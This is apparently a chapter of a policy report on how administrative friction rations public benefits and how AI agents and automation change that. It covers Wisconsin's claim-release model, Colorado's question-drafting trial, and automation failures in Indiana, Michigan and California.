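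The other study, *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019), gives ordeals more support. The researchers randomly split about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over into three groups. All were on Medicaid, and so probably qualified for food stamps, but didn't get them. One group received nothing new, another a letter saying they probably qualified, and the third a similar letter with the phone number of a service that would help them apply. After nine months, 6%, 11% and 18% had enrolled, respectively.

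People who enrolled because of the letters or the help were less needy than those who enrolled without them, with higher incomes and fewer illnesses, as ordeal theory predicts. But about 75% of applications succeeded in all three groups, so the extra applicants qualified about as often. The 70% who never phoned in response to either letter looked needier than those who did. The friction had kept out both people who could manage without the money and people too ill, poor or isolated to answer an offer of help, and the letters brought in mainly the first group.

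The first sort shows a weakness in the ordeal argument as a defence of what agencies do. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the person who would gain only 10 units also qualifies for the payment. An economist dividing a fixed sum may prefer that he not claim, but an agency can't act on that preference, because the legislature has already decided that he should have the money. If the agency uses tedious forms to discourage him, it is applying a stricter eligibility rule than the one in the statute.

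### When software fills in the form

Paperwork can separate needy people from others only while it is a burden. In the earlier example, a $2,000 payment is worth 150 units to a needy person and 15 to the others. If an AI agent takes over nine-tenths of the work of claiming, the burden of the form falls from 16 units to 1.6 for anyone with an agent. The less needy then claim again, and the bill doubles to $400,000. The agency could respond by making the paperwork ten times as burdensome.

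| Work the form demands | Needy, no AI agent | Needy, with agent | Less needy, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | Claims, gains 134 | Claims, gains 148.4 | Claims, gains 13.4 |
| 160 units | Gives up | Claims, gains 134 | Stays away |

The tougher form keeps the less needy out again, but it also keeps out every needy person who has no agent, so it now selects claimants partly by their access to software. This simple example assumes that agents do the same share of the work for everyone. If they help the needy more, for instance by turning an unreadable form into a few spoken questions, the tougher form does less damage. Needy people who have an agent are plainly better off with the original form than they were before agents.

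Indonesia's small ordeal would weaken as well. Better-off families there stayed away because the trouble outweighed a slim chance of passing. If an agent could apply for them, they would have no reason not to try. Only the asset test would then screen them out, and it let through some 5 to 10% of people with well over the target income.

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, expects the same for British services. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* he describes asking an AI agent whether his council tax band (the valuation group that sets his local tax) was too high. It told him at once that all his neighbours were in lower bands. He stopped it there, but believes it would have gone on to collect the evidence, write the appeal and submit it for about 12p. He warns that more friction would start an arms race between governments and citizens that both would lose.

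He is right about forms, deadlines and long letters. Fees and in-person interviews hold up better against AI, because a fee is the same whoever fills in the form and an AI agent can't attend in person. Schmitz and colleagues think such measures would stop most surges. Unfortunately, an agency that wants its ordeal to keep working will be pushed towards these barriers, which are hard on people with little money, a disability or a job with fixed shifts.

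### Barriers against the surge

Norton Rose Fulbright's *A guide to proposed freedom of information reforms in Australia* explains that a 2025 bill would have required a fee, set by regulation, for each request for government documents and each application for review of a refusal. The government's case rested partly on AI. According to a Senate committee report published by the Parliament of Australia, officials told the committee that AI-assisted requests were often very long and hard to understand, and that agencies had no duty to record which requests came from AI. The report's most striking figure, a 2,288% rise in requests in one year at the online safety regulator eSafety, came largely from a campaign to tie up its staff, run mostly through a single website.

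The bill's narrower remedy for that kind of abuse was a power to refuse harassing or frivolous requests, subject to outside review. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research body that wanted a full review of the law first, supported this power. Washington state had already changed its law to let officials refuse requests they believed a bot had produced.

The fees never took effect, so Schmitz and colleagues can't be right when they at one point list them among responses that appear effective. The bill passed the lower house in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on March 5, 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025), after what InDaily Qld's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) called staunch opposition. By October the argument had moved to legal costs. The Point's *‘Financial coercion’* reported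 that crossbench senators were pushing to stop the government from using those costs to deter requests.

Japan blocked comments from certain internet addresses without needing new legislation. The block was quick to impose and probably stopped some automated submissions, but a whole office or university can share one address, and a blocked resident may never learn why her comment failed to arrive. Officials in Japan and Germany also dismissed consultation responses in batches. This is reasonable if someone has checked that the responses are identical.

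Public bodies in Britain report that complaints have grown in both number and length, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* (2026), and the length is as much of a problem as the number. A word limit would shorten a 60-page complaint, which a fee would not. For a first submission, a word limit is probably the easiest of these barriers to defend, because a chatbot can shorten a text as easily as pad it and a person writing unaided seldom needs 60 pages. It becomes dangerous if the agency then refuses people for leaving out facts they had no room to include.

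The Netherlands found another way to reduce volume. Firms there file objections to municipal property valuations on behalf of homeowners. Schmitz and colleagues describe a narrow reform that stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, which gave them less reason to file in bulk while preserving homeowners' right to object.

### Rationing in the open

The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state* describes a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from pursuing a claim but everyone loses when the system jams. The backlog in employment tribunals rose by 55% in a year, which the magazine attributes largely to AI. It argues that twentieth-century governments created broad rights assuming that few people would pursue them to the end. On this diagnosis, one remedy is to create fewer rights that people can easily take to a tribunal.

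Narrowing a right by law at least puts the decision to a vote, and the limit still works however good the agents become. But people who cannot sue also cannot get official mistakes corrected, as many German claimants did by suing jobcentres. Loosemore would rather clarify the rules, and tighten them where necessary, so that fewer cases are worth disputing. He concedes that this would remove grey areas, and that this is a drawback. An official with some discretion can help a family whose situation the drafters never imagined.

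mySociety's advice is to state the criterion. When an agency truly can't serve everyone, it should say what it is rationing on and choose something that fits the purpose of the service, or it will end up favouring people with more resources. The Information Commissioner's Office, which handles British complaints about refused information requests, gives priority to cases with a public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, scores grant applications and then draws lots among those above a cutoff, which spares both sides the work of telling apart proposals that are about equally good.

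A lottery suits grants because nobody has a right to a grant. It would be indefensible for food stamps, which are owed to everyone who qualifies. There an agency can choose only the order in which it decides claims, for example by taking people without food first, and it must still decide the rest within the legal deadline. Charging people to apply for welfare is illegal in many places, as Schmitz and colleagues note, and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, warns in *When AI floods government services* (2026) that fees and extra identity checks may also run into legal limits. Both would prefer that governments pay some benefits automatically, so that nobody has to apply for them.

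A declared limit has a public text and was adopted by someone with the power to do so. A researcher who sends NIH a seventh application knows what stopped her and who is responsible. The applicant who gave up on Missouri's phone line after twenty calls had also met a limit, but no official had set it and she had no decision to appeal. A declared limit may still be a bad one, but people can see it and oppose it, as Australians did when they defeated the proposed fee.

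Surges of legitimate claims will make hidden limits more tempting to governments, because some budgets assume that not everyone eligible will claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit forecasts on past take-up, according to Schmitz and colleagues. If AI agents help many more eligible people claim, the government can find more money, reduce payments or let the process get harder, and it has to defend only the first two in public.

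## What has AI that adds capacity achieved?

When the pandemic left tens of thousands of unemployed people in Wisconsin waiting for benefits, the state bought software that could help staff release a stopped claim but could not refuse one. Mistakes with such a tool are mostly wrongful payments, because a claimant whose claim stays stopped remains in the same queue as before.

### Releasing stopped claims in Wisconsin

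Erin Gilbertson, a former human resources professional, lost her job in Janesville in August 2020. She was certain she had filled in her claim correctly but waited three months for approval, according to KVIA's *Wisconsin hopes to clear unemployment backlog within weeks, as thousands await payments*. From mid-March to late December, Wisconsin handled nearly 8.8 million weekly claims, compared with 7.2 million in the previous four years combined. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *DWD Clears Wisconsin Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2020) adds that the department hired, reassigned or contracted almost 1,300 people to help.

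When the department can't confirm that someone is eligible, it puts a hold on their account, which stops the claim until an official reviews the hold. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *State of Wisconsin FY 2020-21 Single Audit* (2022), 98,915 holds on the accounts of 65,348 people needed review on November 28, 2020.

The department hired Google and a partner firm, SpringML, to train a model on about 2.9 million past holds and officials' decisions on them. The model predicted whether a hold could be removed and gave each prediction a confidence score. Staff checked the predictions against decisions their colleagues had made by hand in November. From January, the department ran every outstanding hold through the model each week. Staff proposed how many to lift, with an estimate of how many would be mistakes, and managers approved the batch. All other holds stayed in place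 for an official to review. The department left out claims under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary federal program, because the program had too little history for the model to learn from.

TMJ4's *Wisconsin unemployment problems persist despite tech giant support* reported that the $1.1 million contract required a staff member to make the final decision on eligibility. In practice, officials approved thousands of holds at a time, and the department could not show the auditors that anyone had reviewed each one.

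### When did the backlog end?

Accounts of when Wisconsin cleared its unemployment backlog differ by more than seven months. The department's new head, Amy Pechacek, announced on December 30, 2020 that it had cleared the backlog of regular claims. Yet in August 2021 StateScoop's *Google's AI helped Wisconsin clear unemployment backlog* reported that officials had "finally" cleared the backlog, which it put at 770,000 applications. Ho and colleagues also describe a backlog of 770,000 claims persisting in 2021.

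The department cleared the backlog in December only in the narrow sense that it had assigned every regular claim older than 21 days to an adjudicator, an official who decides disputed claims. Schulte (2021) explains in *Wisconsin cleared one backlog of unemployment claims in late 2020* that this counts as processing a claim by the US Department of Labor's measure. About 500 adjudicators still had 9,000 claims to decide. Wisconsin Radio Network gave a higher figure of 22,100 people who had waited three weeks or more. The department did not count people whose identity it was still checking, which may explain part of the difference. Urban Milwaukee's *State Clears Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2020) noted that the announcement also left out claims for additional pandemic assistance.

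By March 2021, only about 2,100 claims were waiting for an adjudicator's decision. The queue of old regular claims therefore ended between late December and March, and the August reports publicized this months later. The 770,000 figure is too large to be the queue in late 2020, when fewer than 100,000 people had claims pending, so it probably counts applications over a longer period.

### What the auditors found

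Between December 2020 and June 2021, the department used the model to remove 169,257 holds. Staff and the model together removed 3.0 million in the fiscal year that ended that June, so the model's share was under 6%. If removals were even through the fiscal year, its share in the months when it was in use was about a tenth. Ho and colleagues suggest 22.5% for those months, but they spread the 3.0 million over two calendar years.

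The model mattered much more in December. From December 11 to 18, the department used it to lift 45,913 holds, equal to 46% of those waiting in late November. The department expected 10,400 to 10,900 of those removals (22.7% to 23.7%) to be mistakes. Across the whole period, the weekly projected error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%, and managers had set no rate at which they would refuse a batch.

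Some mistaken removals led to wrongful payments, but not all did, because a claimant might have had another hold or turned out to be eligible. Staff told the auditors that the department's errors had become more common in routine federal accuracy checks since it began using the model. State law does not let the department recover money it overpaid through its own error, so the public bore the cost and claimants did not have to repay it.

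The auditors' main complaint was that the department tested the model before using it and then stopped checking. The department replied that the law hadn't changed, so the original tests still held, and that retraining the model on recent decisions would teach it to copy its own output. The auditors pointed out that they had asked for monitoring, not retraining. Checking a sample would have taken little work. If officials had decided 400 randomly chosen holds again, without seeing the model's predictions, they could have measured an error rate near 23% to within about four percentage points. The department argued that a small sample would be no more accurate than its earlier tests, but those tests used decisions from before the winter and couldn't show whether the claims had changed since.

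The department's own projections contradict a senior official's later claim, quoted by Ho and colleagues, that the software "made no mistakes", but they do not show that using the model was wrong. At an error rate of 23%, the department lifted more than three holds correctly for each one it lifted by mistake. That ratio is poor for ordinary times, but it is easier to defend in a December when many people had waited months without an income and staff were making mistakes too. The department estimated its overall improper payment rate at 15.93%, better than the national average but above the federal limit of 10%.

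### People left in the slow queue

The projected error rates covered only the holds the department lifted, not how many valid claims the model left for staff or how long those claims took. By 2022, the department was paying 80% of initial claims within one to three days, according to WisPolitics. But in February of that year, nearly 7% of first payments arrived more than eight weeks late, even though claims had fallen below pre-pandemic levels. Low unemployment explains much of the speed of the fast payments, and nobody has shown that the model caused the delays.

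The tool also did nothing for people whose claims officials had refused. About 15,000 appeals were waiting for a judge in December 2020, and more than 16,000 were by late February 2021. Federal rules require states to resolve 80% of appeals within 45 days. Wisconsin met that deadline for 17.5% of appeals in May 2021, according to WisPolitics' *DWD officials working to modernize systems following latest LAB report* (2021). Some of the people waiting were presumably entitled to the money, and they needed more judges or fewer wrong refusals.

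### Colorado tries the tool against its own staff

Wisconsin had no comparison group, so its results combine the effects of the model, 1,300 extra people and a recovering economy. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a different tool, run with Colorado's unemployment agency and the US Department of Labor.

Eligibility for unemployment insurance depends on why a job ended. The worker and the employer each give an account, and if the accounts differ or leave something out, an adjudicator sends written questions to one or both. This can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep spreadsheets of stock questions, which they adapt to each case.

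The researchers built a tool to draft the questions. One language model suggests topics from the initial claim, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among them or adds instructions, and a second model writes questions that she can edit, delete or add to. Claimants' records could not leave the agency's systems, so the team used small versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They trained the second model on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

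Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims by people who had quit their jobs, usually ten claims a week, and used the tool every other week. The researchers gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. One adjudicator was promoted partway through, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800. Six people from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing where they came from. Some pairs included the questions the agency had originally sent, or an unedited draft by the model.

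On average, the tool saved four seconds per draft, a difference that chance could easily explain. It sped up some cases that were already quick, but in harder ones the adjudicators lost the time they had saved on writing because they had to edit the draft. They also asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 against 3.8 without it, which meant a little more work for claimants and employers. The reviewers' preferences were as follows.

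| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Trial staff with the tool and without it | 750 | No reliable difference |
| Model alone and the questions originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% |
| Trial staff without the tool and the questions originally sent | 105 | Trial staff 56%, original 26% |
| Trial staff with the tool and the model alone | 202 | Clearly the staff with the tool |

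All eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved them time, and all eight said they needed to edit its drafts.

In the trial, the model's drafts were better than the agency's old ones, but adjudicators working without the tool beat the old drafts by a wider margin. So the software can't explain why drafts in the trial were better than those from the agency's ordinary work. An agency that had only surveyed its staff, or only compared the model's drafts with its old ones, would have bought the software, although that comparison was small and its result fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for the better drafts. The volunteers may have been better than average, they had no backlog, and people often take more care when they know they are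 being studied. If the lack of a backlog made the difference, an agency might gain as much by giving each adjudicator fewer cases.

The tool did seem to help two adjudicators, who said it often pointed out topics they would have missed. The reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool, and the drafts they wrote without it had been weaker than their colleagues'. This suggests the tool could make a claimant's chances depend less on which official gets her case. But the group is very small, and the researchers formed it from the adjudicators' own answers about the tool, so the result needs a second trial with new staff.

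Magesh and colleagues also expect the model to help in a surge, when an agency hires many inexperienced people, because they judge that it performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in good conditions. That seems a little generous, since the reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the model's. A 2026 model would probably write better questions than this small one, but it might not save more time, because someone still has to read the claim closely enough to know whether the questions are the right ones. The trial also did not test whether better questions lead to faster or more accurate decisions, which the researchers leave for later work.

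### Robots in the food stamp office

Saving time on one step does not always shorten the whole process. In 2021 Connecticut worked with the consultancy Deloitte to introduce a software robot for food stamp renewals. The program followed fixed rules and did not need AI. It read each renewal and sorted it by whether the household's circumstances had changed. If it found that a case needed no review, staff didn't have to check its work.

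Ho and colleagues report from a federal study that the average number of days to a decision rose. The robot saved time mostly on the simplest cases, which were already quick. A similar robot in Georgia did not speed up decisions either. Officials thought that poor training had made staff distrust the robots and repeat their work. In one state, some workers assumed that the robot's notes asking for a manual review came from a lazy colleague.

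Days to decision is an imperfect measure because an office may be waiting for a claimant to send a document. Georgia's robot cases also had less than a quarter of the usual error rate, though they were generally easier. Even so, an agency that counted only the minutes the robot saved would have reported a success, although families waited longer to hear about their renewals.

### Nevada's five-minute appeals

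Nevada has gone further than Colorado, which uses AI to draft questions. It signed a $1 million contract with Google for a tool that analyses the transcript and evidence from an unemployment appeal and recommends a decision. According to Ho and colleagues, officials said the tool would cut the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes. They also said a referee would review every decision, and a committee would monitor the system weekly while Google tuned it and quarterly afterwards.

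The state had run dozens of tests before signing, but a forecast of speed doesn't show that the recommendations are accurate. If a referee needs hours to reach a decision from the transcript and documents, five minutes is enough to read the recommendation but not the evidence behind it. A former deputy director at the US Department of Labor told a reporter that pressure to clear a backlog made this "a little bit concerning", since people tend to accept what a machine suggests. An error also does more damage in Nevada than in Wisconsin's queue. Wisconsin's model could leave an entitled person waiting for an official, whereas a bad recommendation in Nevada could confirm a wrongful refusal at the stage meant to correct it.

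Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reported in 2026 that Florida's lawmakers had budgeted for an AI system to check food stamp eligibility. New Hampshire was using Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks for food stamps and Medicaid begin in 2027, and states are giving some of the added work to AI. Part of the capacity they gain may therefore go to checking the same people more often instead of deciding more claims.

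### Speed and due process

A faster decision can still be wrong, and an agency under pressure will notice the speed first. Magesh and colleagues saw that software sellers' demonstrations dealt almost entirely with processing speed. Ho and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the Colorado team, argue that evaluation is itself part of due process. Americans who qualify for a benefit have a property interest in it, so the Constitution does not let the government take it away without fair procedure. An agency that doesn't know how often its software errs can't know whether its procedure is fair. Ho and colleagues also argue that lawsuits by a few claimants can't police systems that handle millions of cases, so the agency has to measure errors itself. They say that adopting AI without measuring errors probably also violates the ban on arbitrary agency action and the rules on public purchasing.

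The argument is strongest for software that refuses claims or cuts payments. A tool that only releases money takes nothing from the people it pays, so due process gives them little ground to object, and wrongful payments like Wisconsin's are mainly a public spending problem. Due process could still matter to people whose claims stay on hold, if their wait grows.

Evaluation also takes up some of the staff time it is meant to protect. Colorado's adjudicators and quality staff spent weeks on old cases while the agency had a backlog of live cases. But a promising program can be denied further funding if it has not been tested enough. In 1989 the US tax service tested a program that led its phone staff through the questions to ask a caller, and early results suggested that the accuracy of their answers rose by 21 percentage points. Congress's auditors then found that the service had not considered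 whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the service had done more testing.

### Paying people who never apply

All of these tools start with a claim, so they can't help people who never file one. In the Pennsylvania food stamp experiment, even a letter and an offer of help got only 18% to enroll. If a government already holds the records that show who is eligible, it can start paying without waiting for a claim. This removes more friction than any other way of adding capacity, because nobody has to find a form, fill it in or wait in a queue. People who would have given up on applying also get the money.

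Ho and colleagues note that by May 2024, 48 American states could decide a Medicaid application on the spot, and 28 of those had automated most such decisions. Wisconsin had gone further years before its unemployment model, by enrolling some people in Medicaid automatically. Enrollment rose, but the state was also making it easier to apply, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from automatic enrollment. Enrolling people this way only required matching databases, not a model that predicts what an official would decide.

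The method works only where existing records can settle the question. Income and age often appear in them, but the reason someone left a job does not, so Colorado's adjudicators have to ask. The records also miss people, often the poorest, who have no payroll entry or a wrong address. Those people need a way to apply, and someone has to look for them, or the agency may treat its database as a complete list of those entitled.

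The effect of an error also depends on what the agency does with the match. HMRC used travel records to stop Child Benefit, so a family that cancelled a holiday could lose its payments. If an agency uses a match to start payments, a false match costs public money, and a family missing from the records is no worse off as long as it can still apply.

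## How did automation shut eligible people out of US benefits?

Between 2007 and 2021, Indiana, Michigan and California each automated part of a benefit program and ended up cutting off, penalizing or refusing many people. Indiana replaced local caseworkers with websites and call centers. Michigan automated fraud accusations, and California stopped more than a million unemployment payments because of a consultant's list. All three episodes are over, and none involved the language models that agencies are now testing.

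### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

Until 2007, local caseworkers in Indiana met in person with families applying for food stamps, Medicaid or cash assistance and guided them through the forms. Governor Mitch Daniels considered this system wasteful, error-prone and open to fraud. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to handle applications and renewals online and by phone. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers, though the state still made the final decisions on eligibility.

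The plan had plausible benefits. The conservative Heritage Foundation argued in *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana* that it would serve recipients better. Someone who works shifts might well prefer a phone call to a morning at the welfare office.

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how each step of a claim became a task in a computerized queue, so callers reached a different operator every time. The call centers soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so families had to send in papers the county office already had. About 11,000 documents were waiting in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had been lost.

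One missing document was enough for a denial. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices did not identify the mistake, so families could not correct it. In its later lawsuit against IBM, the state described a woman with terminal cancer who missed a renewal interview because she was in the hospital and lost her benefits even though she phoned the call center to explain.

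### Fifty-nine counties and the rest

Indiana switched 12 counties to the new system in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It halted the rollout in January 2009 because the system was working so badly. By then, 59 of the state's 92 counties, with 48% of its welfare caseload, had switched. Wu and Meyer used the unfinished rollout to measure the system's effect, with records on nearly 3 million recipients. They left out the two most populous unautomated counties because they were too different from the automated ones to compare.

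The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the others, but the comparison is still valid if enrollment in the two groups would otherwise have kept moving together, as food stamp enrollment had for the previous 18 years. The comparison group matters because a recession was pushing enrollment up during the rollout. For example, food stamp enrollment might rise from 1,000 to 1,200 in an ordinary county and from 1,000 to 1,020 in an automated one. A before-and-after count would show 2% growth in the automated county, even though it had 15% fewer recipients than it would have had without automation.

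After a year, enrollment in the automated counties was 15% lower for food stamps, 24% lower for cash assistance and 4% lower for Medicaid. Wu and Meyer got nearly the same result for food stamps when they added counties just across the state line to the comparison. Enrollment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed.

The three programs differ mainly in how often people must prove again that they qualify. Families on cash assistance renewed every six months and had to report every change in income between renewals. Food stamp recipients renewed every six to twelve months, and Medicaid recipients usually once a year. Because families on cash assistance also tend to be worse off, and so might have coped less well with the call centers, Wu and Meyer compared the programs using only people who had been enrolled in all three before the rollout. Over three years,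 these people's cash assistance enrollment fell by 11.5%, their food stamp enrollment by 4.2% and their Medicaid enrollment by almost nothing. Since these were the same people, the gap must come mostly from the programs, and a family that renews more often has more chances to lose a document.

### Who dropped out

Wu and Meyer linked the welfare records to tax returns from before the rollout to see who was missing. The average income of new food stamp recipients in the automated counties was 8.9% lower than it would have been without the system, so the people who gave up while applying were mostly better off. At renewal, the system instead pushed out worse-off people. Recipients who left the program had incomes 7.9% lower, and were 5.1% more likely to be in a household with a disabled member, than the people who would ordinarily have left.

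This helps explain why earlier studies of burdens disagree. The Pennsylvania experiment, in which friction mainly kept out less needy people, involved new applicants. Many people apply when they are only briefly short of money, and some of them give up if applying is too much trouble. The people who have to renew repeatedly include the poorest and sickest, who depend on the benefit most and may be least able to follow up on a lost fax.

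Food stamp recipients in the automated counties became slightly poorer on average. An official who looked only at that average could have concluded that the system was directing help to the right people, even though it was dropping some of the neediest at renewal.

Some of the people who left probably didn't qualify. Indiana's food stamp overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, as the state had hoped, although those figures cover the whole state, not just the automated counties. Wu and Meyer can't say how many of the missing recipients were eligible, but they argue that the system still probably wasn't worthwhile, because the people wrongly refused were mostly the needier ones.

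Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and returned eligibility decisions to local offices, keeping some of the new technology and adding more contact with caseworkers. Four years later, the gap in cash assistance had closed, perhaps because time limits keep most families from staying on that program for long. Medicaid enrollment, however, was still 2% lower in the counties that had been automated. This estimate is less certain than the food stamp result and does not hold up under a stricter test that allows for shocks shared by neighboring counties. If it is right, a system that lasted about two years kept some people from getting health insurance for at least four more.

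Other states kept moving claims online and onto the phone. By 2016 every state offered online food stamp applications, call centers or telephone interviews, up from ten in 2002. The problem in Indiana was that nobody answered the phone, nobody was responsible for a particular family, and the agency treated its own lost paperwork as the family's failure, rather than remote claiming itself.

### Michigan turns a mismatch into fraud

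From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide that people had committed fraud. In many cases no employee looked at the file first.

Some errors arose because employers reported pay to the agency by the quarter, while people claim unemployment benefits by the week. If a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, a computer that spread that sum evenly over 13 weeks would show her earning $500 in each of the eight weeks when she was claiming benefits. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency acknowledged in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that in some cases the wages on file did not come from the weeks when the person had claimed. According to Government Technology, officials would neither confirm nor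 deny that they had also had trouble moving records from a 30-year-old mainframe.

A finding of fraud carried a penalty of four times the disputed sum, the highest in the country. Someone overpaid by $1,000 could therefore owe $5,000, which the agency could take from her wages or tax refund. Penalties and interest went into a fund that, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Lawmakers used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

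### What was wrong 93% of the time?

The best-known figure for MiDAS is a 93% error rate. Ho and colleagues apply it to nearly 40,000 people accused of fraud, but it comes from a smaller group. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. A year later, the agency had reviewed all the cases that nobody had appealed. Meanwhile, the state auditor had published a figure for appeals, which Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) converted into a 92% error rate.

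| Share of fraud findings overturned | Findings counted |
|---|---|
| 93% | Computer-only findings reviewed in 2016, just over 20,000 |
| 92% | Findings that people appealed |
| 85% | All 40,195 computer-only findings that nobody appealed |
| 44% | 22,589 unappealed findings that the computer began and an investigator then handled |
| 70% | All 62,784 unappealed findings |

The 85% figure is the best measure of what the computer did alone. If it includes the 2016 batch, the agency must have reversed only about three-quarters of the computer-only cases it reviewed later, a lower rate than in the early batch. The 44% figure is lower, but the computer chose which cases went to an investigator, so the investigators may not account for the whole difference.

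According to the agency, most of the people it cleared of fraud in its last review had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. If so, many of them owed a repayment but should never have faced the penalty. The agency was judging its own mistakes, so there is some reason to doubt this. Even if it was right, it had demanded five times what people owed and called them criminals. Prosecutors had charged some of them, and in 2017 the state dropped the cases against 186 people (WKAR, 2017).

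The agency now says it wrongly accused about 40,000 people. It stopped issuing computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, made the change binding in a federal court agreement in 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million. A separate class action ended with a $20 million settlement, which got final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement was open only to people who had to pay, or who lost a tax refund, without any chance to give their side. Bridge Michigan counted more than 3,000 of them, about 8% of those accused. Their payments averaged at most about $6,700 each, after nearly nine years of litigation.

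During the pandemic, Michigan's agency made the opposite mistake by turning off anti-fraud checks to get money out quickly. It paid more than $3.3 billion to people with no record of work or wages in the state, according to an audit described by The Washington Times (2023). Its attempts to recover pandemic payments led to another class action, which it settled in 2025 for $55 million with more than 23,000 workers. On November 9, 2026, the agency replaced its computer system. The new one automates standard steps so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

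### California freezes 1.1 million claims

California faced the kind of fraud that Michigan had stopped looking for. In the first ten months of the pandemic, its Employment Development Department (EDD) processed more than 16 million unemployment claims, and its backlog at one point passed 1.6 million. Insurance Journal's *California Suspends 1.4M Virus Unemployment Claims* (2021) reported that the department had paid thieves who used the name of a sitting US senator, as well as prisoners on death row. Bank of America, which issued the benefit cards, told lawmakers it had found about 345,000 fraudulent claims worth about $2 billion.

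In December 2020 the department hired a fraud consultant to screen nearly 10 million claims for suspicious features. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped paying them without warning anyone. To restart a payment, the claimant had to prove who she was through a new online identity service. (News reports gave the number of suspended claims as 1.4 million, but the department sent only 1.1 million of those people to the identity check.)

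*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Petek, 2022), a report by the state's Legislative Analyst, found that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims the screen flagged, or about 55%, were legitimate. These claimants went several weeks without their benefits.

Failing to respond was also poor evidence of fraud. On February 18, 2021, the department said that 409,000 people had verified their identity, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. About 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to, and 71,000 had given up or failed. Many of the unopened emails surely were for fraudulent claims that had been abandoned. But on Petek's final count, about 190,000 more people proved legitimate after that date, when the freeze had already lasted some seven weeks.

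### The case for the freeze

The strongest argument for California's decision to stop payments is the amount of money the state was losing. The state estimates that suspicious or confirmed unemployment fraud during the pandemic totaled about $20 billion. If thieves held all 500,000 flagged claims that nobody confirmed, each week of payments at the average state benefit of about $330 would have cost $165 million. Petek suggests that the department should have given people 30 days' notice before stopping their payments. On these assumptions, the notice would have cost about $700 million, and the state would have recovered little of it.

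The freeze held back about $200 million a week from the 600,000 legitimate claimants, who had lost their jobs. Even if the state later paid them in full, a check in March doesn't undo the harm to a family that couldn't pay the rent in January. Someone who considers only the total might still favor the freeze, since money paid to a thief is usually gone for good. But the $700 million is an upper limit, because some of the 500,000 were probably eligible people who gave up.

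The agency could have avoided much of this choice because the risk was so uneven. Suspected fraud made up about $18.7 billion, or 13%, of the $146 billion paid out by temporary federal programs, which at first lacked ordinary safeguards. In the regular state program, it was $1.3 billion out of $35 billion, or under 4%. Petek thinks even this is too high, because the department counted people as fraudulent if they did not answer its request for proof of identity. The true figure may have been as low as $100 million. Immediately freezing the most suspicious federal claims and giving everyone else notice would have stopped much of the theft and spared many of the people who were owed money.

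In September 2020, a team appointed by the governor had also warned the department that its anti-fraud measures delayed payments to everyone and did not prevent fraud. About 40% of applications went to staff for a manual check, in part because of trivial mismatches, such as a middle initial on one record and a full middle name on another. The team recommended buying identity software so that fewer claims would have to wait for staff.

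The federal programs that attracted most of the fraud have since expired. Petek asked lawmakers to have auditors look at a random sample of refusals, because little was known about why the department turned people down.

### Refused claims leave the queue

Eligible people in these states could lose benefits without any official intending it. Indiana hoped to save money and make claiming more convenient, Michigan wanted to catch fraud, and California was trying to stop organized theft. All three systems shifted the burden of proof to claimants whenever a document was missing or a record looked odd. Wisconsin, under the same pressure as California, used its software only to release claims.

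Refusals also made the agencies' figures look better. IBM's call-center workers sometimes fell so far behind that they recommended denying claims early to make their work look timely. They then advised people to reapply or appeal, which could take months. In Michigan, MiDAS closed more than 40,000 fraud cases without using investigators' time, but some of the work moved to appeals. The appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), although it had begun to rise before MiDAS started.

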